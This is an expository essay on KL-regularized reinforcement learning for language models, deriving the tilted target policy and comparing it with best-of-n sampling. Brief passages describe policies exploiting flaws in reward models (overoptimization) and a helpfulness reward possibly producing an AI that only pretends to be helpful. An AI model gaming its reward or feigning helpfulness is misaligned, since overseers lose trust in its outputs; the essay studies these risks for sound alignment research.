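# KL-regularized reinforcement learning as amortized best-of-n selection

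## Selecting answers by sampling and by training

KL-regularized reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both use scores to get better answers out of a language model. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, developers train the model so that a single answer tends to score well, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, usually measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The two methods are implemented very differently, but their mathematical effects are very similar, since both make the original model's high-scoring answers more common and its low-scoring ones rarer. Some researchers therefore describe training as a way to amortize search, meaning that the work is done once and spread over many later uses.

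If KL-regularized reinforcement learning does amortize best-of-n selection, a trained model is roughly a best-of-n sampler that did the work of sampling during training, and it makes sense to ask what n it corresponds to. But if the description is only loosely right, that n could mislead anyone who uses it to judge how strongly training has pushed a model toward its reward.

### Policies and scores

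A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer gives the probability of that answer, so for a fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over complete answers. This makes the model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on current training practice, points out that the language-model case is usually much simpler than the classical one. In the classical case, each action can change the situation for the next, as when a thermostat acts, the room warms or cools, and the thermostat acts again. With a chat model, the prompt is the situation, the entire answer is one action, and the episode ends with a single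 score.

The reference policy is the model against which drift is measured, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that developers most often use the instruction-tuned model (one trained to answer questions instead of just continuing text) but sometimes use an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. Readers of a drift figure need to know which reference it uses, because a released model has typically gone through several rounds of training, and its distance from the last checkpoint is a poor guide to its distance from the first.

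The score, or reward, comes from one of two places. For qualities that no program can check, such as clarity or helpfulness, developers use human comparisons of answers to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer as input and outputs a number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a dataset called PRISM. A user asked who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred the second answer. The standard statistical treatment, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's. A gap of 1 then means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of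 the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

The preferred answer about South Africa was also longer and more careful in tone. A reward model fitted to thousands of such pairs may learn to reward accuracy, length or tone, and the labels alone don't determine which.

For mathematics, code and formal proofs, developers can often use a verifier instead, which is a program or model that accepts or rejects an answer. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and a short script extracts the final number and compares it with 77. For a programming task, the verifier runs the function on unit tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, though some set-ups give partial credit. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier's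 verdict as the training reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that applies RLVR to software proofs, lists theorem provers among the usual checkers. A verifier gives a cleaner signal than a reward model, but it can still miss things people care about. For example, the script above would accept a derivation full of errors if it ended in 77.

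### Two ways to use a score

Best-of-n needs only a model and a way to score its answers. It doesn't change the model's parameters, and it uses only the ranking of the answers, so it doesn't matter whether the best one wins by 0.01 or by 10. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, sixteen independent attempts contain at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81% (this is called pass@k, here with k = 16), and a verifier can identify it. But the system has to generate sixteen answers to every question for as long as it is in use. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

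Training changes the model's probability of giving each answer. The common methods are policy-gradient methods, which sample answers from the current policy, score them, and adjust the model's parameters to make answers that score above a baseline more likely and those below it less likely. They then repeat the cycle with the updated policy. An answer's advantage is its score minus the baseline. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how far they let one batch of answers change the policy.

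Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the remaining reward at each token, and uses that prediction as the baseline. It also divides each token's new probability by its probability when the answers were sampled, and removes the incentive to move this ratio further once it leaves a narrow band around 1.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping range of proximal policy optimization but drops the value network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in a group of four passes the verifier, its advantage is about +1.7, and each of the other three gets about −0.6.

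GRPO suits RLVR because a verifier scores an answer only once it is finished, which makes it difficult to predict the score token by token. But when every answer in a group passes, or every one fails, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Lambert reports that many teams therefore filter their training problems beforehand, keeping those that the starting model solves perhaps 20 to 80% of the time. Best-of-n has the same limitation, since it has no correct answer to select when all n are wrong.

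Real pipelines combine the two methods. To build its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek ran large-scale RLVR, sampled from the resulting checkpoint, filtered the outputs into a dataset of roughly 800,000 samples, fine-tuned on that dataset, and then ran another round of reinforcement learning. It would be hard to tell which part of such a model's skill came from sampling and which from training.

### KL divergence and the penalty on drift

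KL divergence is the average log ratio of the new policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's, taken over answers drawn from the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one good and one bad. The reference policy gives each half the time, and the new policy gives the good one three quarters of the time. The log ratio is ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.405 for the good answer and ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.693 for the bad one, so the KL is 0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693, or about 0.13 nats.

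Best-of-2 sampling from the same reference policy gives exactly the trained policy's distribution, because it returns the bad answer only when both draws are bad.

A policy that always gave the good answer would have a KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while one that always gave an answer the reference gives once in a thousand tries would have a KL of ln 1000, about 6.9 nats. Because KL averages over the new policy's answers, it becomes large when the new policy often gives answers that the reference almost never would. Omitting answers raises it much less, so a policy can drop half of the reference's answers, by probability, with a KL of only 0.69 nats.

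One reason to penalize drift from the reference policy is to keep the text fluent. Lambert's examples of optimization gone wrong include repeated text, switches of language, too many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in badly wrong answers. Another reason is to limit exploitation of the reward model. Liu and colleagues warn that an unrestrained policy may exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model instead of improving. The score that training optimizes is usually called the proxy reward, and the gold reward represents what people want. Overoptimization means raising the proxy reward so far that the gold reward falls. A KL penalty plausibly helps with both problems, because text that is very improbable under the reference policy is often gibberish, and a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data.

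The objective is average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β is the penalty strength and a smaller β allows more drift. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β).

Practice has partly moved away from the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, described most RLVR systems as using GRPO with the standard KL term. Lambert instead reports that many teams training reasoning models, including those behind Magistral and Skywork OR-1, removed the penalty as training runs grew longer and rewards became harder to exploit. These models don't necessarily drift without limit. Lambert also describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who argue that when a new task has many solutions, training on a policy's own samples favours those close in KL to the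 starting model. But removing the penalty is awkward for the theory, because β sets the amount of selection in the formula, and for these models β is zero.

### The claim and its three parts

The claim is that training does once the selection that best-of-n repeats for every query. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe fine-tuning as moving the computation of inference into training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, build a theory on this idea and study two ways to do it, fine-tuning on the winners of best-of-n and KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Their reward is unusual because it measures the model's own confidence in its answer, but both methods work with any score.

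Suppose training takes as much compute as generating T answers, and the trained model needs one answer per query where the original model needed n. Ignoring the compute used for scoring, the savings equal the compute used for training after T/(n − 1) queries. For example, if n = 16 and T is 3 million, that takes 200,000 queries.

Training can capture much of the gain from sampling several answers. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model toward a sharpened version of its own distribution, which favours the answers that were already most likely. A single answer from the trained model recovered 94% of the gain that the untrained model got from 16 candidates. The training used no outside reward, so this is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning against a reward model or a verifier.

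The claim combines three statements, about the objective of training, the result it actually produces, and what this implies about the strength of optimization. A reader can accept one and doubt the others.

KL-regularized training aims at the policy that maximizes its objective, and one can calculate how close that policy is to the distribution of answers that best-of-n produces. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compares the two and cites results that they are asymptotically close, provided that rewards are bounded and some regularity conditions hold. That guarantee does not cover rewards under which a few rare answers get enormous scores.

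Only experiments can show what policy training actually produces. Liu and colleagues describe the objective as a target that PPO solves only approximately. Training takes a finite number of steps, and all prompts share the same parameters, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. The result can fall short of the target. In *Sharpen Without Search*, changing one coefficient in the loss raised the effective power applied to the original probabilities from 1.19 to 2.02. Training can also find answers that sampling from the reference policy would not, because after every update the new answers come from the updated policy. Huang and colleagues prove that a version of reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can succeed even when the starting model gives good answers too rarely for fine-tuning on best-of-n winners to work.

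A trained policy and a best-of-n sampler with the same KL from the reference may not exploit the reward's flaws to the same degree. They would if their distributions were identical, but if the distributions match only approximately, we would need separate evidence, because the flaws may be in rare answers, which contribute little to an average measure of closeness.

Whether a trained model matches best-of-n matters to anyone evaluating it, because best-of-n has limits that are easy to prove. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound on the KL of best-of-n from the reference policy, which is at most ln n − 1 + 1/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,024. Best-of-n also returns an answer with at most n times its probability under the reference policy, because the answer must first appear among the n draws. If the reference policy gives some harmful answer once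 in 100,000 tries, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in 100,000, however high its reward. If a trained model were exactly a best-of-16 sampler in a single draw, the same guarantee would apply to it. An evaluator could then preview the effects of training by sampling from the untrained model in batches of 16 and looking at the highest-reward answer in each.

Policy-gradient training does not impose such a ceiling by itself. A thousand updates that each make an answer 1% more likely multiply its probability by about 21,000. That would raise the probability of that one-in-100,000 answer to roughly one in five, provided that training samples it, or something close to it, along the way. Lambert reports that in practice, methods such as PPO end up at a much higher KL than best-of-n does, so an evaluator can't assume that a heavily trained model has the same limits as best-of-n sampling.

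## Deriving the policy that KL-regularized training aims at

A few lines of algebra give the formula for the policy that KL-regularized training aims at. They also show that every other policy scores lower on the objective, and by how much.

### From the objective to its maximizer

Fix a prompt. Write p(y) for the probability of answer y under the reference policy, q(y) for its probability under the policy in training, and r(y) for its reward. The objective is

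J(q) = average of r(y) − β × KL(q‖p).

KL(q‖p) is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)). Both averages run over answers drawn from q, so they combine into one:

J(q) = average of [r(y) − β ln(q(y)/p(y))].

Now take −β outside the average. That leaves ln(q(y)/p(y)) − r(y)/β inside it, and since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), everything fits under a single logarithm:

J(q) = −β × average of ln[q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

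This is nearly a KL divergence between q and a policy with probabilities p(y) exp(r(y)/β). The trouble is that those products don't usually add up to 1. Call their sum over all answers Z, and divide each product by it. The result is the tilted policy:

t(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Replacing p(y) exp(r(y)/β) with Z × t(y) in the previous line gives

J(q) = β ln Z − β × KL(q‖t).

Z doesn't depend on q, so training can change only the second term. By Gibbs' inequality, KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The tilted policy is therefore the unique maximizer, and its score is β ln Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the result along these lines. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) relies instead on the strict concavity of the objective. A blend of two different policies always scores higher than the average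 of their scores, so two policies can't both have the highest score.

Any policy q other than the target t falls short of the maximum by β × KL(q‖t). This KL measures distance from the target, while the KL in the penalty measures drift from the reference. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the same identity for tasks with many steps, where the KL is taken over whole sequences of states and actions.

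Because the shortfall contains the factor β, a given shortfall allows a larger KL from the target when β is small. At β = 0.5, a policy within 0.01 of the maximum score has a KL of at most 0.02 nats from the target, so the two must be almost the same. At β = 0.01, the same shortfall allows a KL of up to 1 nat. When the penalty is weak, policies with nearly equal scores can therefore behave very differently, and a training curve that has levelled off near the maximum is poor evidence that the policy has reached its target.

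### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, exp(reward/β) is 1 for the first answer, 7.39 for the second and 54.6 for the third. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.900, 0.665 and 0.546, which add up to Z = 2.111. Dividing by Z gives tilted probabilities of about 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26. The mean reward rises from 0.11 to about 0.83, and the KL divergence from the reference is about 0.92 nats.

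The tilted policy's score on the objective is 0.83 − 0.5 × 0.92, or about 0.37, which matches β ln Z. The reference policy has no penalty and scores 0.11. A policy that always gave the third answer, the best one, would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.5 × ln 100 = 2.30, so at this penalty strength it would score −0.30, worse than the untrained reference policy.

Leaving out the best answer altogether lowers the score less. A policy that never gives the third answer, but otherwise keeps the tilted policy's proportions, scores 0.22, which is more than two fifths of the possible improvement over the reference. KL(q‖t) penalizes omissions lightly, even when the omitted answer has the highest reward.

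Changing β moves the target as follows:

| β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 1.81 | 3.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000002 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 2.00 | 4.60 |

The tilted policy approaches the reference policy as β grows, and concentrates on the answer with the highest reward as β shrinks toward zero, where its KL approaches ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Most of the change here happens between β = 1 and β = 0.25. This range depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β copied from another project is therefore a poor guide to the amount of selection unless the rewards have a similar spread.

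### Reading off the consequences

Z cancels when we compare two answers. The odds of the first against the second under the tilted policy are their odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's.

An answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, however high its reward. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) observe that one training method whose target is a tilted reference policy can only preserve or reweight the kinds of output already present in the reference. Language models typically give every text some positive probability, though, so the practical limit is on how much an answer's probability can rise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, tilting multiplies that probability by at most exp(1/β), which is about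 7.4 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The converse also holds, since every answer the reference policy can give keeps a positive probability if its reward is finite. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from this that a KL penalty prevents collapse onto one or a few answers. In the table's last row, however, all three answers have positive probability, but one has 99.96% of the total.

 

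GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, the target itself concentrates its probability on a few answers. The two results are compatible, because a policy can give every answer some probability and still have almost no variety.

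Answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy at every β. If a verifier accepted both the second and the third answer in the example, the second would remain nine times as likely as the third. A correct solution that the reference policy rarely gives therefore stays rare relative to a common one, even after tilting toward correct answers.

Reward gaps, by contrast, affect the odds between two answers exponentially. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(gap) is the odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, so tilting multiplies the odds between the two answers by those preference odds raised to the power 1/β. With a gap of 1, 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Tilting multiplies that answer's odds against the other by about 2.7 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, where the penalty is weaker, it multiplies them by about 22,000, which is enough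 to turn a moderate majority preference into near certainty.

The formula can also be inverted to find a reward from a policy. Any policy q that can produce the same answers as the reference p is the tilted policy for the reward β ln(q(y)/p(y)), so calling a trained model "a tilted policy" without specifying the reward and β is uninformative. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses this inversion to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Only reward differences enter the Bradley–Terry model, so Z cancels. This avoids computing Z, which, as *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) points out, would often mean summing over an infeasible number of answers.

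### Rewards of 0 and 1

With a verifier, the formulas become simple enough to use by hand. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) expresses them in terms of the reference policy's pass rate, the probability that one of its answers passes. Tilting gives every passing answer the same factor, exp(1/β), so it multiplies the odds of passing by that factor. A 90% pass rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. Dymetman suggests that developers choose a target pass rate and calculate β from it, since β has no obvious meaning by itself.

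As β approaches zero, the tilted policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with all failing answers removed and the probabilities of the passing ones scaled up in proportion. Of all the policies that always pass, it has the smallest KL from the reference, ln(1/pass rate), which is 2.3 nats for a pass rate of 10%. Evaluators can use this value as an upper limit on the tilted policy's KL. If a trained policy has a KL of 5 nats on a prompt with that pass rate, it isn't the tilted policy for that verifier at any β, and it has probably changed more than the balance between right and wrong answers.

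At exactly β = 0, the objective no longer has a unique optimum. A policy scores 1 whether it always gives the same correct solution or spreads its probability over a thousand correct solutions. The filtered model is still a natural benchmark for teams that train against verifiers without a KL penalty, but the formula gives no reason to expect training to reach it.

The amount of selection also varies across prompts, even when they share one β. The β that raises a 10% pass rate to 90% multiplies the odds of passing by 81. The same β raises a 0.1% pass rate to only 7.5%, and a 50% pass rate to 98.8%. The KL is 0.25 nats on the prompt that starts at 0.1%, 1.76 on the one that starts at 10%, and 0.63 on the one that starts at 50%. An average KL over a mixed set of problems can hide differences this large.

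### Training as Bayesian updating

Dymetman traces the KL-regularized objective to work on optimal control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and credits Ziegler and colleagues (2019), among others, with bringing it to language-model training. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gathers the earlier work into a framework now known as control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem in probability. Levine adds a yes-or-no variable for whether each step is optimal, sets the probability of "yes" to exp(reward), and asks which actions are likely given a "yes" at every step. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior probability of each course of action by the exponential of its total reward.

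Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) apply this to language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the reference policy as a prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and the tilted policy as the posterior.

This reading can be taken literally in the three-answer example. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes the rewards −2, −1 and 0 and leaves the tilted policy unchanged. At β = 0.5, exp(reward/β) is then 0.018, 0.135 and 1, and these values can serve as acceptance probabilities. A program could draw an answer from the reference policy, accept it with the matching probability, and repeat until it accepts one. The accepted answers would follow the tilted policy exactly, and each would take about 26 draws on average. Korbak and colleagues count this general kind of filtering as one way to approximate a posterior. Training is another, called variational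 inference, which searches a family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior.

The Bayesian reading distinguishes two kinds of failure. The target policy may be wrong because the reward doesn't capture what people want, or the target may be right but training may fail to reach it. The two failures have different remedies, but the kind of failure can't be identified from a trained model's poor answer alone.

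Korbak and colleagues also draw the stronger conclusion that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximizing reward without a KL term makes models degenerate, while methods that match a target distribution without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work well. The first claim now looks weak for verifiable rewards, where many teams have dropped the KL penalty, but it is more convincing for learned reward models.

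They concede that their account leaves some regularities unexplained. One is that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during training, as Bai and colleagues (2022) found. The tilted policy does predict this if rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Tilting then raises the mean by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the KL. But real rewards needn't be normally distributed, and a policy partway through training needn't be a tilted policy, so this is at best a partial explanation.

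The comparison with Bayes' rule needs adjusting when an action's reward depends on chance. Suppose an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0.5 or a gamble that gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and that its reference policy gives both actions equal probability. At β = 0.5, conditioning on success favours the gamble by 2.3 to 1, even though its average reward is only 0.2, because exponentiating the rewards gives the rare win a large weight. Levine describes this as risk-seeking behaviour, since it amounts to assuming that the agent will be lucky, and removes it by keeping the real-world odds fixed during inference. The posterior then matches the policy that KL-regularized training aims at, which favours the safe action by 1.8 to 1. The problem doesn't arise for a chat answer with a fixed score, but it can for an agent that runs programs or searches the web.

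### Whether a model should give only its best answer

Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes average reward gives only the highest-scoring answer, or some mixture of the tied answers if several share the top score. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and regard it as a flaw in the objective that would remain even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

Some alignment researchers disagree. They argue that if one answer is best, a model that varies its answers will sometimes give a worse one. Someone who asks for the shortest path through a maze has no use for a random choice among the ten shortest. If users want variety, in their view, the reward should include it. For example, when a model gets several attempts at a problem, training could reward it for solving the problem given that the earlier attempts failed, which would favour new approaches without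 reference to the original model. These critics see closeness to a model of web text as a convenient substitute for saying what one wants. They still see practical uses for the KL penalty, such as keeping the policy exploring and stopping it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up.

One reply is that no available reward deserves that much trust. A Bayesian who doubts the evidence gives the prior some weight, and human text already contains a good deal of knowledge and judgment that a reward model would otherwise have to learn. A second reply is that some users want a model of what people know and write, so fidelity to the original distribution is part of the goal. On the practical side, Korbak and colleagues add that the spread of a model's probability over several answers shows how uncertain it is, and that the single most likely output is often worse than one chosen using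 many samples, for example by majority vote.

Rewards usually score one answer at a time, but variety is a property of a set of answers, so even a reward that ranked every answer correctly would omit it. The critics are right that a reward for the whole set would be a better remedy than keeping the policy close to the reference, and the KL penalty is a crude substitute until someone builds such a reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves toward the critics' position by attributing the pressure to collapse to the average-reward objective itself, which the KL term only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

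### Conditioning predictive models

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (*Conditioning Predictive Models*, 2023) have a safety reason to care whether training produces a posterior. They propose using a pretrained language model as a predictor and getting useful work from it by conditioning, which means asking what text would follow if some observation were true. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) might preserve this kind of model or produce something else, such as an agent with its own goals. They call the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, and say that if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true.

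On this view, a larger penalty coefficient β gives a smaller update, and setting it to zero amounts to treating the reward as absolute truth. Rewards act as log-probabilities, so one practical suggestion is to ask people how likely an answer is to have some property and use the logarithm of their estimate as the reward. If raters give an answer an 80% chance of being harmless, its reward is ln 0.8. At β = 1, tilting multiplies its probability by 0.8 before renormalizing, which is what Bayes' rule requires. At β = 0.5, the factor is 0.64, as if the model had received the same evidence twice. Where such estimates aren't available, Hubinger and colleagues recommend at least bounding the reward to limit the size of the update.

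It can be unclear which condition a given reward imposes. A reward of 1 for a cat in the camera frame corresponds to conditioning on a cat, but a reward for helpfulness could correspond to "this is a very helpful AI" or to "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Both conditions produce high-scoring answers, and the formula can't be used to distinguish them because it includes only answers and their scores.

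Hubinger and colleagues also note that models trained this way often lose variety in ways the theoretical limit doesn't predict, which suggests the models may depart from that limit in other ways too. They don't consider the loss of variety bad in itself, because pretrained models assign some probability to text that no human would write, and a predictor of humans may be safer if it doesn't.

### What the derivation assumes

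The proof lets q be any probability distribution over answers. A real policy is a neural network with a fixed number of parameters, and Korbak and colleagues warn that such a network may be unable to represent the posterior t. Dymetman shows that maximizing the objective over any restricted set of policies still means minimizing KL(q‖t). But the closest available policy needn't resemble t, and it may be much narrower, because KL(q‖t) only lightly penalizes a policy for leaving out answers that t includes.

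The proof also identifies the maximizer but doesn't show that training finds it. Some developers, for example, stop training early instead of using a penalty. Hubinger and colleagues doubt the formal result covers that case, though they suspect the practical difference is small. A policy stopped at 2 nats from the reference is as far from it as some tilted policy, but it may have shifted probability toward different answers.

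## Computing the best-of-n distribution and matching it to a KL penalty

Best-of-n sampling also has an exact formula, so we can match each n to a penalty strength β and compare the best-of-n and KL-regularized distributions at the same KL. With an accept/reject verifier, the two can be identical for a given prompt, but the β that makes them identical generally varies between prompts. With graded scores, they usually differ, but often only slightly.

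### The maximum of n uniform draws

We can sort the possible answers to a prompt from lowest to highest reward and lay them end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each answer a segment as long as its probability under the reference policy. Sampling from the reference policy is then the same as picking a random point on the line and returning the answer there. Best-of-n picks n random points and returns the answer at the rightmost one.

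The rightmost point lies to the left of some position u only if all n points do, which happens with probability u^n. So if answer y's segment runs from G(y) to F(y), best-of-n returns y with probability

b(y) = F(y)^n − G(y)^n.

F(y) is the probability that a reference answer scores no higher than y, and G(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation under the assumption that no two answers have the same reward.

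In the three-answer example, the segments end at 0.90, 0.99 and 1. Best-of-10 returns the first answer with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, the second with probability 0.99^10 − 0.9^10, or 0.56, and the third with the remaining 0.10. The mean reward is 0.75 and the KL from the reference is 0.90 nats. The tilted policy at β = 0.5 has almost the same KL, 0.92 nats, but its probabilities are 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26. Ten draws include the second answer 61% of the time and the third less than 10% of the time, so best-of-10 mostly returns the second. Tilting gives the third answer much more weight because its score is higher.

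### KL and win rate when answers rarely repeat

A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so the segments are usually tiny and we can treat positions on the line as continuous. The reference policy then has a density of 1 everywhere, and best-of-n has a density of n × u^(n−1). The log ratio at position u is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Under best-of-n, the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

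KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The win rate is the probability that a best-of-n answer scores higher than a single fresh answer from the reference policy. The comparison involves n + 1 draws, each equally likely to score highest. The fresh answer scores highest one time in n + 1, so the win rate is n/(n + 1).

| n | KL from reference (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
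| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 adds about 4 nats of KL divergence but barely changes the win rate, so the win rate is a poor measure for distinguishing strong selection from extreme selection. It also counts wins by the score used for selection, and people might judge the same pairs differently.

### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

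Beirami and colleagues cite six papers that treat the KL formula as exact, and prove that it is only an upper bound. The picture of the line helps to explain why. The formula measures how far best-of-n shifts the chosen point, but the text depends only on which segment the point falls in. Best-of-n also favours points near the right-hand end of each segment, which adds to the KL of the points without changing the text. Merging points into segments can therefore lower the KL divergence, but never raise it.

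When a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 1/2^n. Its KL from the model therefore rises toward ln 2, or 0.69 nats, as n grows, but never exceeds it. The formula ln n − (n − 1)/n keeps growing, and gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. Even at n = 2, it gives 0.19 nats, while the true value is 0.13.

The error is small when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice. If no answer has a reference probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats for n = 16. For n = 1,000 the bound is about 2 nats, too large to guarantee a small error. Once n times the probability of the highest-reward answer is well above 1, the error grows roughly as the logarithm of that product.

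For short factual answers, the formula can overestimate the true KL after relatively few draws. Beirami and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on a few prompts, using the answer's log-likelihood as the reward. On prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true KL at around 20 draws. They chose these prompts by hand, so the test doesn't show how common such cases are.

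The true KL can also rise in steps, which the smooth formula doesn't capture. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the best of five possible answers has a probability of one in 10,000. The KL levels off early and then climbs again around n = 10,000, when the best answer starts to appear in the samples.

A better estimate is ln[(1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε], where ε is the reference probability of the returned answer. The numerator is the probability that this answer appears at least once in n draws. Averaged over returned answers, the estimate is never below the true KL, and it levels off when the true KL does. It is nearly 1 nat too high when repeats are rare. Beirami and colleagues propose a refined version that removes this excess. They conjecture that its average is also an upper bound, which they support with tens of thousands of random numerical tests but do not prove.

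The formula overstates the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model, so published plots of reward against KL that use the formula make best-of-n look worse than it is.

### Converting a KL into an equivalent n

Rearranging the formula gives ln n + 1/n = KL + 1, so n is roughly exp(KL + 1) for all but the smallest KLs. Subtracting 1 from this estimate makes it more accurate. A policy 3 nats from its reference has an equivalent n of about 54, and one at 10 nats has about 60,000. Near zero KL, exp(KL + 1) is a poor estimate, giving 2.7 instead of 1 for a policy that hasn't changed.

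Equivalent n is computed from the formula, so it has the same problem with repeated answers. In the two-answer case, a KL of 0.65 nats converts to n = 4, but best-of-n needs 7 draws to reach that KL, and no number of draws reaches 0.7 nats.

Averaging the KL over prompts causes another problem, because the equivalent n grows exponentially with KL. Suppose training moves a policy by 1 nat on half the prompts and by 9 nats on the other half. The average of 5 nats converts to an n of about 400, but converting the two halves separately gives about 6 and 22,000.

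A policy can also move away from the reference policy without selecting for reward. Suppose training makes a model start every answer with a phrase that the reference policy uses to start one answer in a thousand, and changes nothing else. The KL is 6.9 nats and the equivalent n is about 2,700, even if the phrase has no effect on the score. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) makes the general point that selection rules with equal KL can produce different gains. KL is also very hard to estimate from a limited sample of long texts, as Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) point out in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. In their experiments, answer lengths varied widely, but the estimated KL did not reflect this.

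### Best-of-n as the optimum for a different reward

The best-of-n density n × u^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) ln u + ln n). This has the same form as the tilted policy, with ln u in place of the reward and 1/(n − 1) in place of β. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) conclude in *BOND* that best-of-n exactly solves a KL-regularized problem whose reward is the logarithm of the answer's quantile, the share of reference answers that score no higher.

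Inverting the tilting formula gives a reward for any target distribution, but this one is unusually simple. The identity also shows why 1/(n − 1) isn't comparable to the β of an ordinary training run. Best-of-16 corresponds to β = 0.067 when the reward is the log-quantile, but with a reward model's raw scores, the same β could be a strong or weak penalty depending on their scale.

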